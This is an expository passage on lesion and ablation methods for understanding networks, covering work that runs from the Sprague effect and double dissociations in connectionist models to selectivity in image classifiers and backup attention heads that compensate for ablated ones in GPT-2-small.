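Suppression from the other side does not explain every loss. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus in macaques, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Visual responses in the colliculus on the same side fell from an average of 43.3 spikes per second to 0.8, while bursts of activity linked to eye movements survived. Silencing the opposite colliculus as well did not restore the visual responses, so the neurons really had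 lost their input. With the nucleus silenced, the monkeys also failed to look at 90% of the targets that appeared where the recorded neurons normally respond, up from 13%. The result need not contradict the work on cats, because the direct pathway from the eye to the colliculus is less prominent in primates than in other vertebrates. But an investigator who suspects a Sprague effect has to perform the second lesion to find out.

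### The same function can be additive or not

Whether a network is irreducible depends on how it is organised, not just on the function it computes. The exclusive-or function (XOR) is a good illustration because it is the textbook example of a function that does not divide between its inputs. Its output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1, so both outputs are still possible when only A is known.

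Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, describes small networks that compute XOR with two hidden units between the inputs and the output. In one design the output fires when both hidden units are active, and in another it fires when either is. Both designs classify the four training examples correctly, but they classify half of the points in the surrounding input space differently. Watson concludes that XOR does not determine a hidden unit's role at all, because each unit's role depends on what the other does.

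One can work out how lesions would affect two such networks. In the "both" design, one hidden unit computes "A or B" and the other computes "not both A and B". In the "either" design, one computes "A but not B" and the other computes "B but not A". The damage below is the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, over the four possible inputs.

| Design | Lesioned unit held at | Unit 1 lost | Unit 2 lost | Both lost | Interaction |
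|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| "Both" | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| "Either" | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| "Either" | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

With the usual zero lesion, the "either" network is perfectly additive although it computes XOR. Each hidden unit takes care of one of the two inputs that call for a 1, and losing it costs exactly that case. The "both" network looks like two parts that work only together. But if the experimenter holds lost units at 1, the two networks change places. The choice of a replacement value, which can exaggerate the importance of one unit, can also create an interaction between two units or make one disappear. (Holding each unit at its average gives the additive pattern in both networks, provided the output's threshold lies midway between the totals it has to tell apart.)

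Whether inputs appear to interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Ay gives the example of a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires with probability 1/(1 + e^−total). Suppose it should fire, and each of four intact inputs adds 1 to the total. The neuron is then right 98.2% of the time. With three inputs it is right 95.3% of the time, with two 88.1%, with one 73.1%, and with none 50%. Each input adds the same amount to the total, so the network is exactly additive on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of firing. On the scale of accuracy, losing one input lowers the score by 2.9 points and losing two lowers it by 10.1, a positive interaction of 4.2 points. This can look like mutual backup, but it arises because accuracy has little room to move near 100%.

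Changing the scale does not always turn the score into a sum of contributions from each unit. The any-two network has the same score with two, three or four units intact, so in such a sum each unit would have to contribute nothing, whatever the scale. The score could then never rise from zero, but it does when two units are intact.

### Senses that have little to do with performance

Writers on complex systems have used "irreducible" and related words for several other properties. Some of these properties limit what a lesion can do, while others do not affect lesion results.

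Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) introduced the idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which the parts of each subsystem are linked much more strongly to each other than to the parts of other subsystems. Over short periods each subsystem behaves almost as if it were alone, and over long periods it responds to the others only through their overall state. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach a common temperature within hours, but differences between rooms last for days. Near-decomposability fails when the links between subsystems are about as strong as those inside them.

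Weak links between subsystems limit how far the effects of damage can spread, so in a nearly decomposable network the assumption that the rest works as before should be roughly true outside the damaged subsystem. But the effects of separate lesions may still not add up. In the network that needs either both a and b or both c and d, the two pairs could be completely separate until the output, which would meet Simon's criterion, and lesioning any one unit would still be harmless.

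*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of modularity for trained classifiers. A network passes if it can be split into smaller components that overlap little and whose combined answers nearly always match the original's. The match has to hold near the decision boundaries, where a slight change to the input would change the answer, because two networks with equal test accuracy can behave differently there. In the paper's experiments, language models largely passed and image models often failed. Each component is roughly what remains after everything outside it is lesioned, so this is a test of sufficiency. However, the method searches for the split that works best, so a network could pass even if none of its individual units had a separate function.

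The philosopher William Wimsatt's *Aggregativity* (1997) gives four conditions for a property of a whole to be merely the sum of its parts' contributions, as the mass of a heap of sand very nearly is. The property must stay the same when one rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones. Adding or removing parts may change its amount but not its character. It must also stay the same when one takes the whole apart and puts it back together. Finally, the parts must not reinforce or inhibit one another in ways that affect the property.

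Lesions test only the condition about removing parts and, through interactions, the one about helping and hindering. A network can therefore pass every lesion test of additivity and still depend on how its parts are arranged. Suppose the four units of the additive network each read a different quarter of a picture. The damage from removing them adds up, but swapping two units might ruin the network, because each has learned to read its own quarter. By Wimsatt's standard, its performance is not a mere sum. The all-four network, by contrast, has interchangeable units but goes from perfect to useless when one is missing.

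Information theory offers another sense, called synergy, which is information that parts carry only jointly. XOR is again the standard example. Each input alone gives 0 bits of information about the output, and the two together give 1 bit. Griffith and Harel (2018), in *Irreducibility is Minimum Synergy Among Parts*, define irreducibility as the information the whole carries about some target minus the information its parts carry separately. Simply adding up the parts' information would count anything they share more than once, so they count it only once. The result depends on what one allows as a part, and they distinguish four strengths of irreducibility, from single elements up to every possible combination short of the whole. They illustrate them with circuits of three elements:

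| What the target contains | Total bits | Beyond single elements | Beyond any division into separate groups | Beyond any two groups, even overlapping | Beyond all smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit from elements 1 and 2 jointly, one from 3 alone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bit from 1 and 2 jointly, one from 2 and 3 jointly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One bit from each of the three pairs | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
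| Whether an odd number of the three are on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit in the top row is irreducible to its elements, but it becomes reducible if elements 1 and 2 are treated as a single part. No such regrouping works in the second row, because element 2 belongs to two groups at once. Lesioning larger groups of units can therefore make a lesion study work only if the network is more like the first. A network can also be irreducible to its units yet divide cleanly into directions in the space of their activity. Griffith and Harel leave open how to count shared information only once. Researchers had proposed several ways to do so but had not agreed on any of them.

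Synergy is a poor guide to the effects of lesions, even when it can be measured. It describes what the units' joint activity reveals in the intact network, whether or not any later unit uses that information. Two units may jointly encode a fact that the network never uses, in which case losing them would not affect its output. Backup units that carry identical information have no synergy between them, but they do have a positive interaction. Apart from a swap of 0s and 1s, the hidden units in the two XOR designs carry exactly the same information about the answer, so any measure of synergy that ignores labels must give the same result for both networks. A zero lesion affects the two networks differently because its effect depends on which state counts as "off".

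### Integrated information, and two networks that behave alike

Integrated information, usually written φ, comes from a theory of consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) starts from the claim that every experience is a unified whole, and requires the same of the physical system behind it. The system's units must determine its past and next states as a whole and not as separate groups. To measure this, one cuts the system into parts in every possible way, finds the cut that does the least damage, and takes that damage as φ. The theory's account of consciousness is heavily disputed, but φ is well defined and can be computed for a small network.

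A cut resembles a lesion because it replaces the signals along certain connections with noise. But φ measures the effect on the system's own states, without reference to a task, and its value comes only from the least harmful cut. In a feed-forward network, where signals never return to an earlier unit, φ is always zero. The first units receive nothing from the others, so cutting the connections into them changes nothing. If the units in the all-four network only send their signals to an output, the network is feed-forward and has no integrated information, even though losing any one unit destroys its performance.

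He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, use φ to show that two networks can behave identically but be organised differently. The first is a recurrent network of four units. At every step, each unit should turn on if an odd number of the other three are on and off otherwise, and the four units follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second is a chain. Its first unit turns on or off at random with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time. In both networks the input is the initial state of unit 1. The output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain.

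The match between the two follows from a little algebra. Write "off" as +1 and "on" as −1, so that testing for an odd number of active units becomes multiplication. After one step, and ignoring mistakes, units 2, 3 and 4 of the recurrent network hold the products

s₁s₃s₄, s₁s₂s₄ and s₁s₂s₃,

where s₁ to s₄ are the initial states. After the second step unit 1 holds the product of these three, which is s₁³s₂²s₃²s₄². The square of +1 or −1 is 1, so everything cancels except s₁. The output is a noisy copy of the input, whatever the other units were doing at the start. Including the mistakes, output and input agree with probability (1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70)/2, or about 57.8%. He and colleagues set the reliability of the chain so that its two copying steps produce exactly the same figure.

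φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. Setting the input and reading the output two steps later cannot distinguish the two networks, however many trials are run, because each result has the same probability in both. But with a sensor that errs 10% of the time, recording one interior unit gives average odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

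The match holds only at a delay of two steps, so reading the corresponding outputs after one step or three would distinguish these two networks. But waiting longer does not help in general. For any network of this type and any chosen delay, He and colleagues construct a feed-forward twin with one copy of the units for each step. The twin gives the same outputs at that delay and has a φ of zero.

Lesions would easily distinguish the original two networks. If unit 4 is replaced with a coin toss, the recurrent network's output no longer carries any information about the input, while the chain's output is unaffected because unit 4 comes after it. But this difference does not measure φ. The chain loses its performance if either unit 2 or unit 3 fails, and losing both does no more damage than losing one, so the effects of its lesions do not add up either. Both networks are therefore irreducible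 in the sense that matters for lesions, although only the recurrent one is integrated.

Integrated information can also change sharply after a tiny change to the network. The standard procedure chooses the cut with the least damage per severed connection but reports that cut's total damage. If all four units of the recurrent network are equally reliable, at about 82%, φ is 1.13 bits. Making one of them even slightly less reliable lowers φ to 0.33 bits, because the procedure then chooses a smaller cut. The network's behaviour barely changes, and neither does the damage any lesion would do.

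Recording from inside a network may not be enough to determine φ. He and colleagues also examined recurrent networks of five units, two of which the experimenter cannot record. A unit's fidelity is 0 if it ignores its inputs and 1 if it never makes a mistake. When the experimenter starts the network in a known state and then only watches, recordings of any length depend on the two hidden units' fidelities only through their product. A pair with fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 therefore cannot be distinguished from a pair with 0.50 and 0.64, although φ can differ between such pairs. Setting one of the hidden units to a chosen value once is enough to tell them apart.

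## What lesions revealed in small and mid-sized trained networks

Training could produce any of the organisations described so far, from a sum of separate contributions to a set of units that work only together. Lesion experiments on trained networks give some idea of which ones it does produce. Psychologists did the earliest of these experiments to find out whether a double dissociation can occur in a network that has no separate parts for the two tasks. If it can, a double dissociation between two patients does not show that the mind has separate parts for the two tasks.

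### Double dissociations in small networks

Tim Shallice wrote in 1988 that nothing yet suggested that two lesions could produce a strong double dissociation in a "properly distributed network", where no single unit or connection has much influence. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for double dissociations in a network with 8 inputs, 8 outputs and 16 hidden units. The network had to copy a string of eight binary digits, but flip the last three if the first four were 0000 or 1111. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 follow the copying rule and 32 follow this sub-rule.

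| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on sub-rule strings |
|---|---|---|
| All weights rescaled equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two connections in the last rows form a clear double dissociation, but Bullinaria and Chater did not think it refuted Shallice. The network had only about twice as many hidden units as the task requires, and a few units and connections had so much influence that losing one was enough to cause a dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater thought that these units and connections performed no identifiable function on their own.

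They also found that chance alone can produce more dissociations than a standard significance test predicts. In 10,000 trials with random weights and no training, 85 showed a difference between rule and sub-rule strings that the test predicts only once in 10,000. On another task, such differences were rarer than the test predicts. Errors presumably come in batches because the strings resemble one another, and the test does not allow for this.

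In 1995 the two concluded that double dissociations disappear as a network becomes more distributed, leaving only single dissociations in which regular items survive damage better than exceptions. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains why, using a network that learned to read aloud. Further practice on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", because both words need the same weight changes. Practice on "pint" made its reading of "tint" worse, and practice on "comb" hardly affected it. Training on one regular word therefore tends to improve others, and the total inputs to the output units for these words end up far from the threshold at which the answer would change. Damage that shrinks all the totals pushes the exceptions across the threshold first.

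This works only if no single contribution dominates a total. Bullinaria compared each hidden unit's contribution to an output with the sum of all contributions. A single contribution can exceed the sum because some of the others are negative. With 30 hidden units, many did, so losing one could change the answer drastically. With 100, very few did. He estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid such drastic changes.

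David Plaut had meanwhile published an apparent counterexample, a network that read 40 words by way of their meanings. Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a meaning, mainly impaired concrete ones. Bullinaria accepts the result and thinks the dispute is over whether to call the two sets of connections modules. The network used both sets for both kinds of word, but it relied more on the clean-up units for concrete words, which had more features in their coded meanings. A psychologist would therefore be wrong to infer from this dissociation that one set reads abstract words and the other reads concrete ones.

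Bullinaria himself then found an exception to the 1995 conclusion. He trained a distributed network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When these were about 30 times as frequent as the regular ones, the network mostly lost regular items under light damage and irregular items under heavy damage. By choosing suitable amounts of two kinds of damage (removing hidden units and cutting connections), he obtained a double dissociation in a network with no specialised parts. This requires a delicate balance, but not a wholly artificial one. Irregular words are the frequent ones in real languages too, because those that people rarely use tend to die out or become regular.

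Selecting rare cases can also produce a double dissociation. *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999) describes an experiment that applied one thousand random lesions to each of several networks that stored knowledge of living and non-living things. On average, only networks with a modular structure showed a double dissociation, but the experimenters could find one in every network they tried by picking rare lesions from each thousand. Neuropsychologists rarely have a thousand patients with comparable injuries, and the patients who become famous are those with the most striking deficits. Chater later concluded that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to uncover cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits.

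Random lesions can also fail to reveal specialised parts that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which 100 serve only long multiplication and another 100 only long division. A random lesion of just 20 units would leave the division units untouched about 0.3% of the time. An experimenter would nearly always damage both skills, and might conclude that the network did not separate them.

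### Comparing the damage with what a unit does

An experimenter can avoid this problem by removing units one at a time and comparing the effect of each removal with the unit's activity in the intact network. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained twenty networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task, again with 16 hidden units, and held each hidden unit at zero in turn. When removed, an average of 4.75 units per network reduced performance more on the sub-rule strings, 3.9 reduced it more on the rule strings, 4.75 reduced it about equally on both, and 2.55 made no difference.

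In one network, the researchers also examined which inputs produced similar activity in each unit. Ten units tracked single digits of the input, and losing them generally hurt performance on the rule strings. Three responded to the sub-rule strings, and losing any of these hurt performance on those strings. The remaining three showed no pattern of activity that the researchers could interpret, and losing them had little effect. A lesion study of this network would have been a fairly good guide to its organisation.

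On a second task, the effects of lesions matched the units' responses less closely. A network with nine hidden units had to classify short logical arguments built on "if … then", "or" or "not both". Losing unit 5 caused 192 errors, all on "if … then" arguments. Losing unit 6 also caused 192 errors, all on "not both" arguments. This was a clean double dissociation, but in the intact network unit 5 responded to "if … then" and "not both" arguments.

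Unit 5 may contribute to "not both" arguments in a way that other units can cover, or no later unit may use that part of its response. Neither recording its activity nor lesioning it alone can show which explanation is right. "If … then" arguments also depended on other units, since losing any one of units 1 to 4 caused between 48 and 96 errors on them. Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation in a network requires some specialisation, though not necessarily the kind the errors suggest. Bullinaria's balanced network is an exception to the claim that specialisation is required. In Medler and colleagues' small networks, however, single units were influential enough to act almost as modules.

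### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned every neuron and every connection of a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had selected both its wiring and its weights, which left it with only 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed description of two frames, and six output neurons represent actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. For each lesion, Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged the scores from 512 trials of 16 games.

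Most neurons made a negligible difference when removed alone. Removing input neuron −1 or −9 seriously damaged play, while removing neuron 4 or −5 improved it. The most damaging connection to lose ran from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 altogether, with this connection and its ten others, did no harm.

Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the inhibitory loop makes neuron 0 overactive, so it outcompetes neuron 4, which stands for one of the actions the intact network chooses most often, and the player's gun too often does nothing. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well removes the excitation, and play recovers.

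Cutting the loop alone does damage, but also cutting the connection from neuron −4 restores function, as in Sprague's cats. Cutting only the connection from neuron −4 is harmless. The interaction between the two lesions is therefore negative and about as large as the damage from losing the loop. The weights were fixed throughout, so the recovery involved no learning or healing. Evolution had added the loop to cancel the troublesome input from neuron −4, although it could have removed that input instead.

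Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned about 70,000 combinations of elements and calculated each element's Shapley value, its average effect across those combinations. Neuron 0, which had seemed irrelevant, now ranked highest, and neuron −4 was the one that hindered play on average. These results changed their picture of the network and led them to the loop and its input. Still, removing neuron 0 alone does not make the network play worse. Its high rank reflects its average effect in networks that have lost many other elements.

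A second check seemed to support the ranking from single lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities, and the lesions that changed them most also tended to lower the score most. The Shapley values had no such relationship to the changes in correlation. So two measurements of the same single lesions can agree even though both fail to detect the same interaction. We cannot tell how common such interactions are from one network that plays rather badly, but a handful of neurons is enough to produce one.

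### Why damage to one half is milder

Schapiro and colleagues' networks linked the names, descriptions and appearance of 48 objects through two pools of hidden units, one for each hemisphere. Damage to both sides impaired naming and word-to-picture matching more than damage to one side, even when the same number of connections was cut.

Schapiro and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that each half is a backup for the other, and found that the halves were no more redundant with each other than units within the same half were. They took the activity of intact networks and left some units out of the analysis, either the same number from each side or twice as many from one side. This made no reliable difference to how well the remaining activity distinguished the objects.

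They traced the difference to the strength of the signals. Cutting the connections into one half distorts its pattern of activity, but also makes the pattern weaker, so it counts for less in the whole. In a simplified version without feedback, they compared the pattern of input that an object's name sends to the hidden units with the pattern its picture sends. The two should be alike, with a similarity of 1. If a fraction L of the connections into the left half remains and a fraction R of those into the right half, each half's similarity falls to L or R, and its weight in the total falls in the same proportion. The overall similarity is then approximately

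L × L/(L + R) + R × R/(L + R) = (L² + R²)/(L + R).

Cutting half the connections on each side gives 0.5, while cutting all the connections on only one side removes the same number but gives 1, because only the intact side remains active.

The formula also implies that a partial lesion can be worse than a complete one. With the left half intact, the similarity is lowest, about 0.83, when roughly 59% of the right half's connections have been removed, and it rises back to 1 as the rest are removed. The simulated networks followed the same U-shaped curve. A partly destroyed part still sends a misleading signal, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson found with badly chosen replacement values. An experimenter who only weakens a part may therefore overestimate how much the network depends on it.

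The formula describes lost connections, not lost units. Removing units did favour one-sided damage in a larger version with feedback, where losing a unit also reduces the input to its neighbours on the same side.

### Units that carry information but are not essential

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for duplication directly. They built two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 20 hidden units. They trained the first in the ordinary way, to about 96% accuracy. They assembled the second from ten small networks, each with two hidden units and trained to recognise only one digit, so they knew in advance where each function was.

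They then measured relay information, the information about the digit that reaches the answer through a chosen set of hidden units and that the other hidden units do not supply. Twenty hidden units can form about a million sets, and checking them all took a day. A shortcut that starts with the full set and repeatedly drops the least informative unit took about 30 seconds, and fewer than 0.9% of sets held more information than the ones it chose.

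In the assembled network, this method found the right pair of units for each digit, and removing either member of a pair usually lost a great deal of information. In the ordinary network, the information was spread irregularly over the units. Many units carried information about a digit, yet removing any one of these from the full set lost little or nothing. The premise that the loss from removing a unit does not depend on which other units are intact clearly fails in this network.

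Lesioning whole sets of units gave better results. Hintze and Adami set groups of units to zero and compared the damage with the relay information each group carried, allowing for group size. This information accounted for at least 75% of the variation in damage in the assembled network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The second figure may be lower partly because they reduced each unit's activity to two levels before the calculations.

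### Does a selective unit matter more?

In image classifiers, researchers had often picked out units that respond strongly to one class of picture and treated them as the meaningful parts of the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂),

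where m₁ is its average activity for the class that excites it most and m₂ its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. In the larger networks their unit was a feature map, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the picture.

Morcos and colleagues set each unit to zero and compared its selectivity with the damage this caused. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for ten kinds of object, it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. Nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers, and in the later ones selectivity and damage were unrelated. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, selective units also mattered no more than others. They suggested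 that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through them may mislead researchers.

Replacing activity with zero did less damage in their tests than replacing it with the mean, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2. The units in these networks cannot have negative activity and many are often silent, so zero is probably a more normal value for them.

They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. When they removed more and more units in random order, these networks failed sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same true labels, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood lesions better than the five that did worst. If this holds generally, single lesions will reveal least in the networks that have learned their task best.

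Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that accuracy over all classes is the wrong thing to measure. They lesioned a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to 73 points, so these two classes account for about half of the loss. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

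The claim that removing a single unit lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points, for more than half the units in one layer, needs some caution. With only 200 test pictures per class, the largest of 365 drops will look sizeable for almost any unit. The results for the bed and waterfall units are more convincing because the drops are large and occur in the expected classes. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

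These results are consistent with those of Morcos and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy *less*, although it reduced accuracy more on the class each unit affected most. A unit can be important for recognising bedrooms but unimportant for classifying photographs in general, so its measured importance depends on which performance function v the experimenter chooses.

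According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the negative result for single lesions, but their cumulative lesions, which removed many units in order of selectivity, suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), Amjad and colleagues ranked the units of two layers together and removed the least selective first. Performance suffered badly, as if selectivity were unimportant. But this order first removed the general features detected in the first layer, which the second layer combines into class-specific ones, so the selective units lost their input. Amjad and colleagues conclude that lesions across several layers at once cannot show whether selectivity is a good guide to importance.

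Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that lesioning a trained network may show that it uses its selective units, but not that it had to develop them to do the task well. They therefore penalised selectivity during training. In a follow-up, they found that networks with less selectivity performed better on naturally degraded images.

### Lesioning units that respond to faces

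Groups of similar units have given some of the clearest positive results. There is a computational reason to expect face and object recognition to rely on separate units. *A tale of two lexica* describes work by Dobs and colleagues (2022), who trained two networks of the same design, one to recognise faces and the other objects. Each did worse than the other on the task it was not trained on. Features that suit one task evidently work less well for the other, so a network that has to do both may do better if it reserves some units for each.

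*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports lesions of face-selective units in a single network that processed many kinds of picture. The experimenters silenced these units in every layer at once and measured the loss of recognition for different categories. Recognition fell more for categories that had activated the face-selective units more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in performance. The correlation was −0.54 when they silenced only the most selective 1% of units in each layer, and −0.60 when they silenced only the face-selective units in the sixth layer. Silencing units selective for different categories produced dissociable deficits.

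They also silenced face-selective units in only the first five layers and recorded from the sixth. The sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply relative to its response to other categories, and silencing units selective for another category had the same effect on the response to that category. The groups in successive layers were therefore functionally connected as well as similar in their responses. But a correlation of −0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the damage, so much of the damage to each category depended on something other than how strongly that category had activated the silenced units.

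## Backup and self-repair in language models

When an experimenter lesions one part of a language model, performance often drops less than expected because later parts make up for the loss within the same run. Researchers call this self-repair, but the weights do not change, so whatever makes up for the loss was already in the intact network.

### Attention heads and the indirect-object task

A language model processes text as a sequence of words or parts of words and predicts the next one. For each word it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to this vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Later parts of the model can use whatever earlier parts have added, so information can usually bypass a lesioned part.

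To carry information from earlier words to the current one, an attention head assigns a weight to each word so far, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds

α₁Wx₁ + α₂Wx₂ + … + αₙWxₙ

to the current word's vector. Here x₁ to xₙ are the vectors of the words so far, and W is a matrix fixed by training. The weights α₁ to αₙ depend on the text, and a head "attends" to the words with the largest weights. The literature calls the blocks of ordinary units between the attention layers MLP blocks (from "multilayer perceptron").

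Li and Janson's sentences about Mary and John are examples of the indirect-object task. After "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2-small does this, using single attention heads as their units. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right name and the wrong one. This log-odds scale is less likely than accuracy to create spurious interactions. The intact model averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

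Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 heads. At the second "John", nine of them detect that the name has already appeared. Four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads give to "John". Three name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to.

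### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the remaining eight heads by accident. Most kinds of head in the circuit had several members, so they lesioned all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name belongs in that position but removes the information about which name it is. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they traced the output again, other heads were supplying the right name. They labelled the eight with the most direct influence "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like name movers in the intact model, while others attend equally to both names or mainly to the wrong one.

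Even with the backup heads included, the 26-head circuit does not contain everything the model uses. If it did, lesioning some of its heads should have the same effect in the whole model as in the isolated circuit. Randomly chosen lesions had similar effects in both, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads for which the two scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact score.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favours networks that can do without any one part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They studied whole layers on a factual recall task and found that lesioning one attention layer caused another to compensate, which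 they called the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of whichever word is currently most likely.

This second finding suggests how a model can compensate without a backup. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the score of "Mary" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Lesioning the head removes both the addition and the subtraction it triggered, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), called this anti-erasure. They attributed another part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If a lesion shrinks the stream from 10 to 8, dividing by its size makes every remaining contribution 25% larger than before. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), describe Rushing and Nanda's study as the most systematic on self-repair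 so far and report its conclusion that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### Joint lesions measure the backup

If the heads that Wang and colleagues found are backups, removing them together with the name movers should lower the logit difference by more than the sum of the drops from removing each group alone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested this in GPT-2-small by setting heads to zero. With all heads intact, the logit difference on their sentences was 2.57.

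| Heads lesioned | Sum of single-head damages | Joint damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Within each group, the damage from removing heads is roughly additive, so the backup relationship is between the groups. Treating each group as one part gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. For random sets of eleven heads, the damage was roughly additive. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remained, so other parts of the model must also favour the right name.

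Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group writes directly toward the right name and away from the wrong one.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers lesioned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution roughly tripled, rising by 1.11. To check that the model depends on this response, Gong and colleagues lesioned the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, which caused a further drop of 0.57. However, the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, slightly more than that of the backups. Those heads include the negative name movers, so much of the "repair" may be the weakening of heads that had been suppressing the answer.

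In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) lesioned single heads by replacing a head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Lesioning the strongest name mover lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. In the reverse experiment, they ran the model on the unrelated names and inserted that head's normal output, which raised the logit difference by 2.58. The head can therefore contribute far more than the model loses without it. One of the heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Lesioning it lowered the logit difference by 1.08, but restoring it alone added only 0.02, because its signal has no effect unless other heads respond to it.

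The heads that most resemble name movers mostly did not take over from them. For three of the four, the effect of lesioning the head differed by less than 0.02 between the intact model and the model without name movers. Lesioning a head that attends equally to both names lowered the score by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were lesioned. The largest change was in a head that attends more to the wrong name. Lesioning it raised the score by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 after the name movers were lesioned. A head's behaviour in the intact model is therefore a poor guide to whether it will serve as a backup.

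Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a case like Sprague's cats, in which further damage restores some of what was lost. Lesioning the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and lesioning the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. But lesioning all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction is about −2.5. If extra damage never helped, the interaction could not be below −1.44. The heads outside the circuit push the output towards the right name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong name when it is lesioned.

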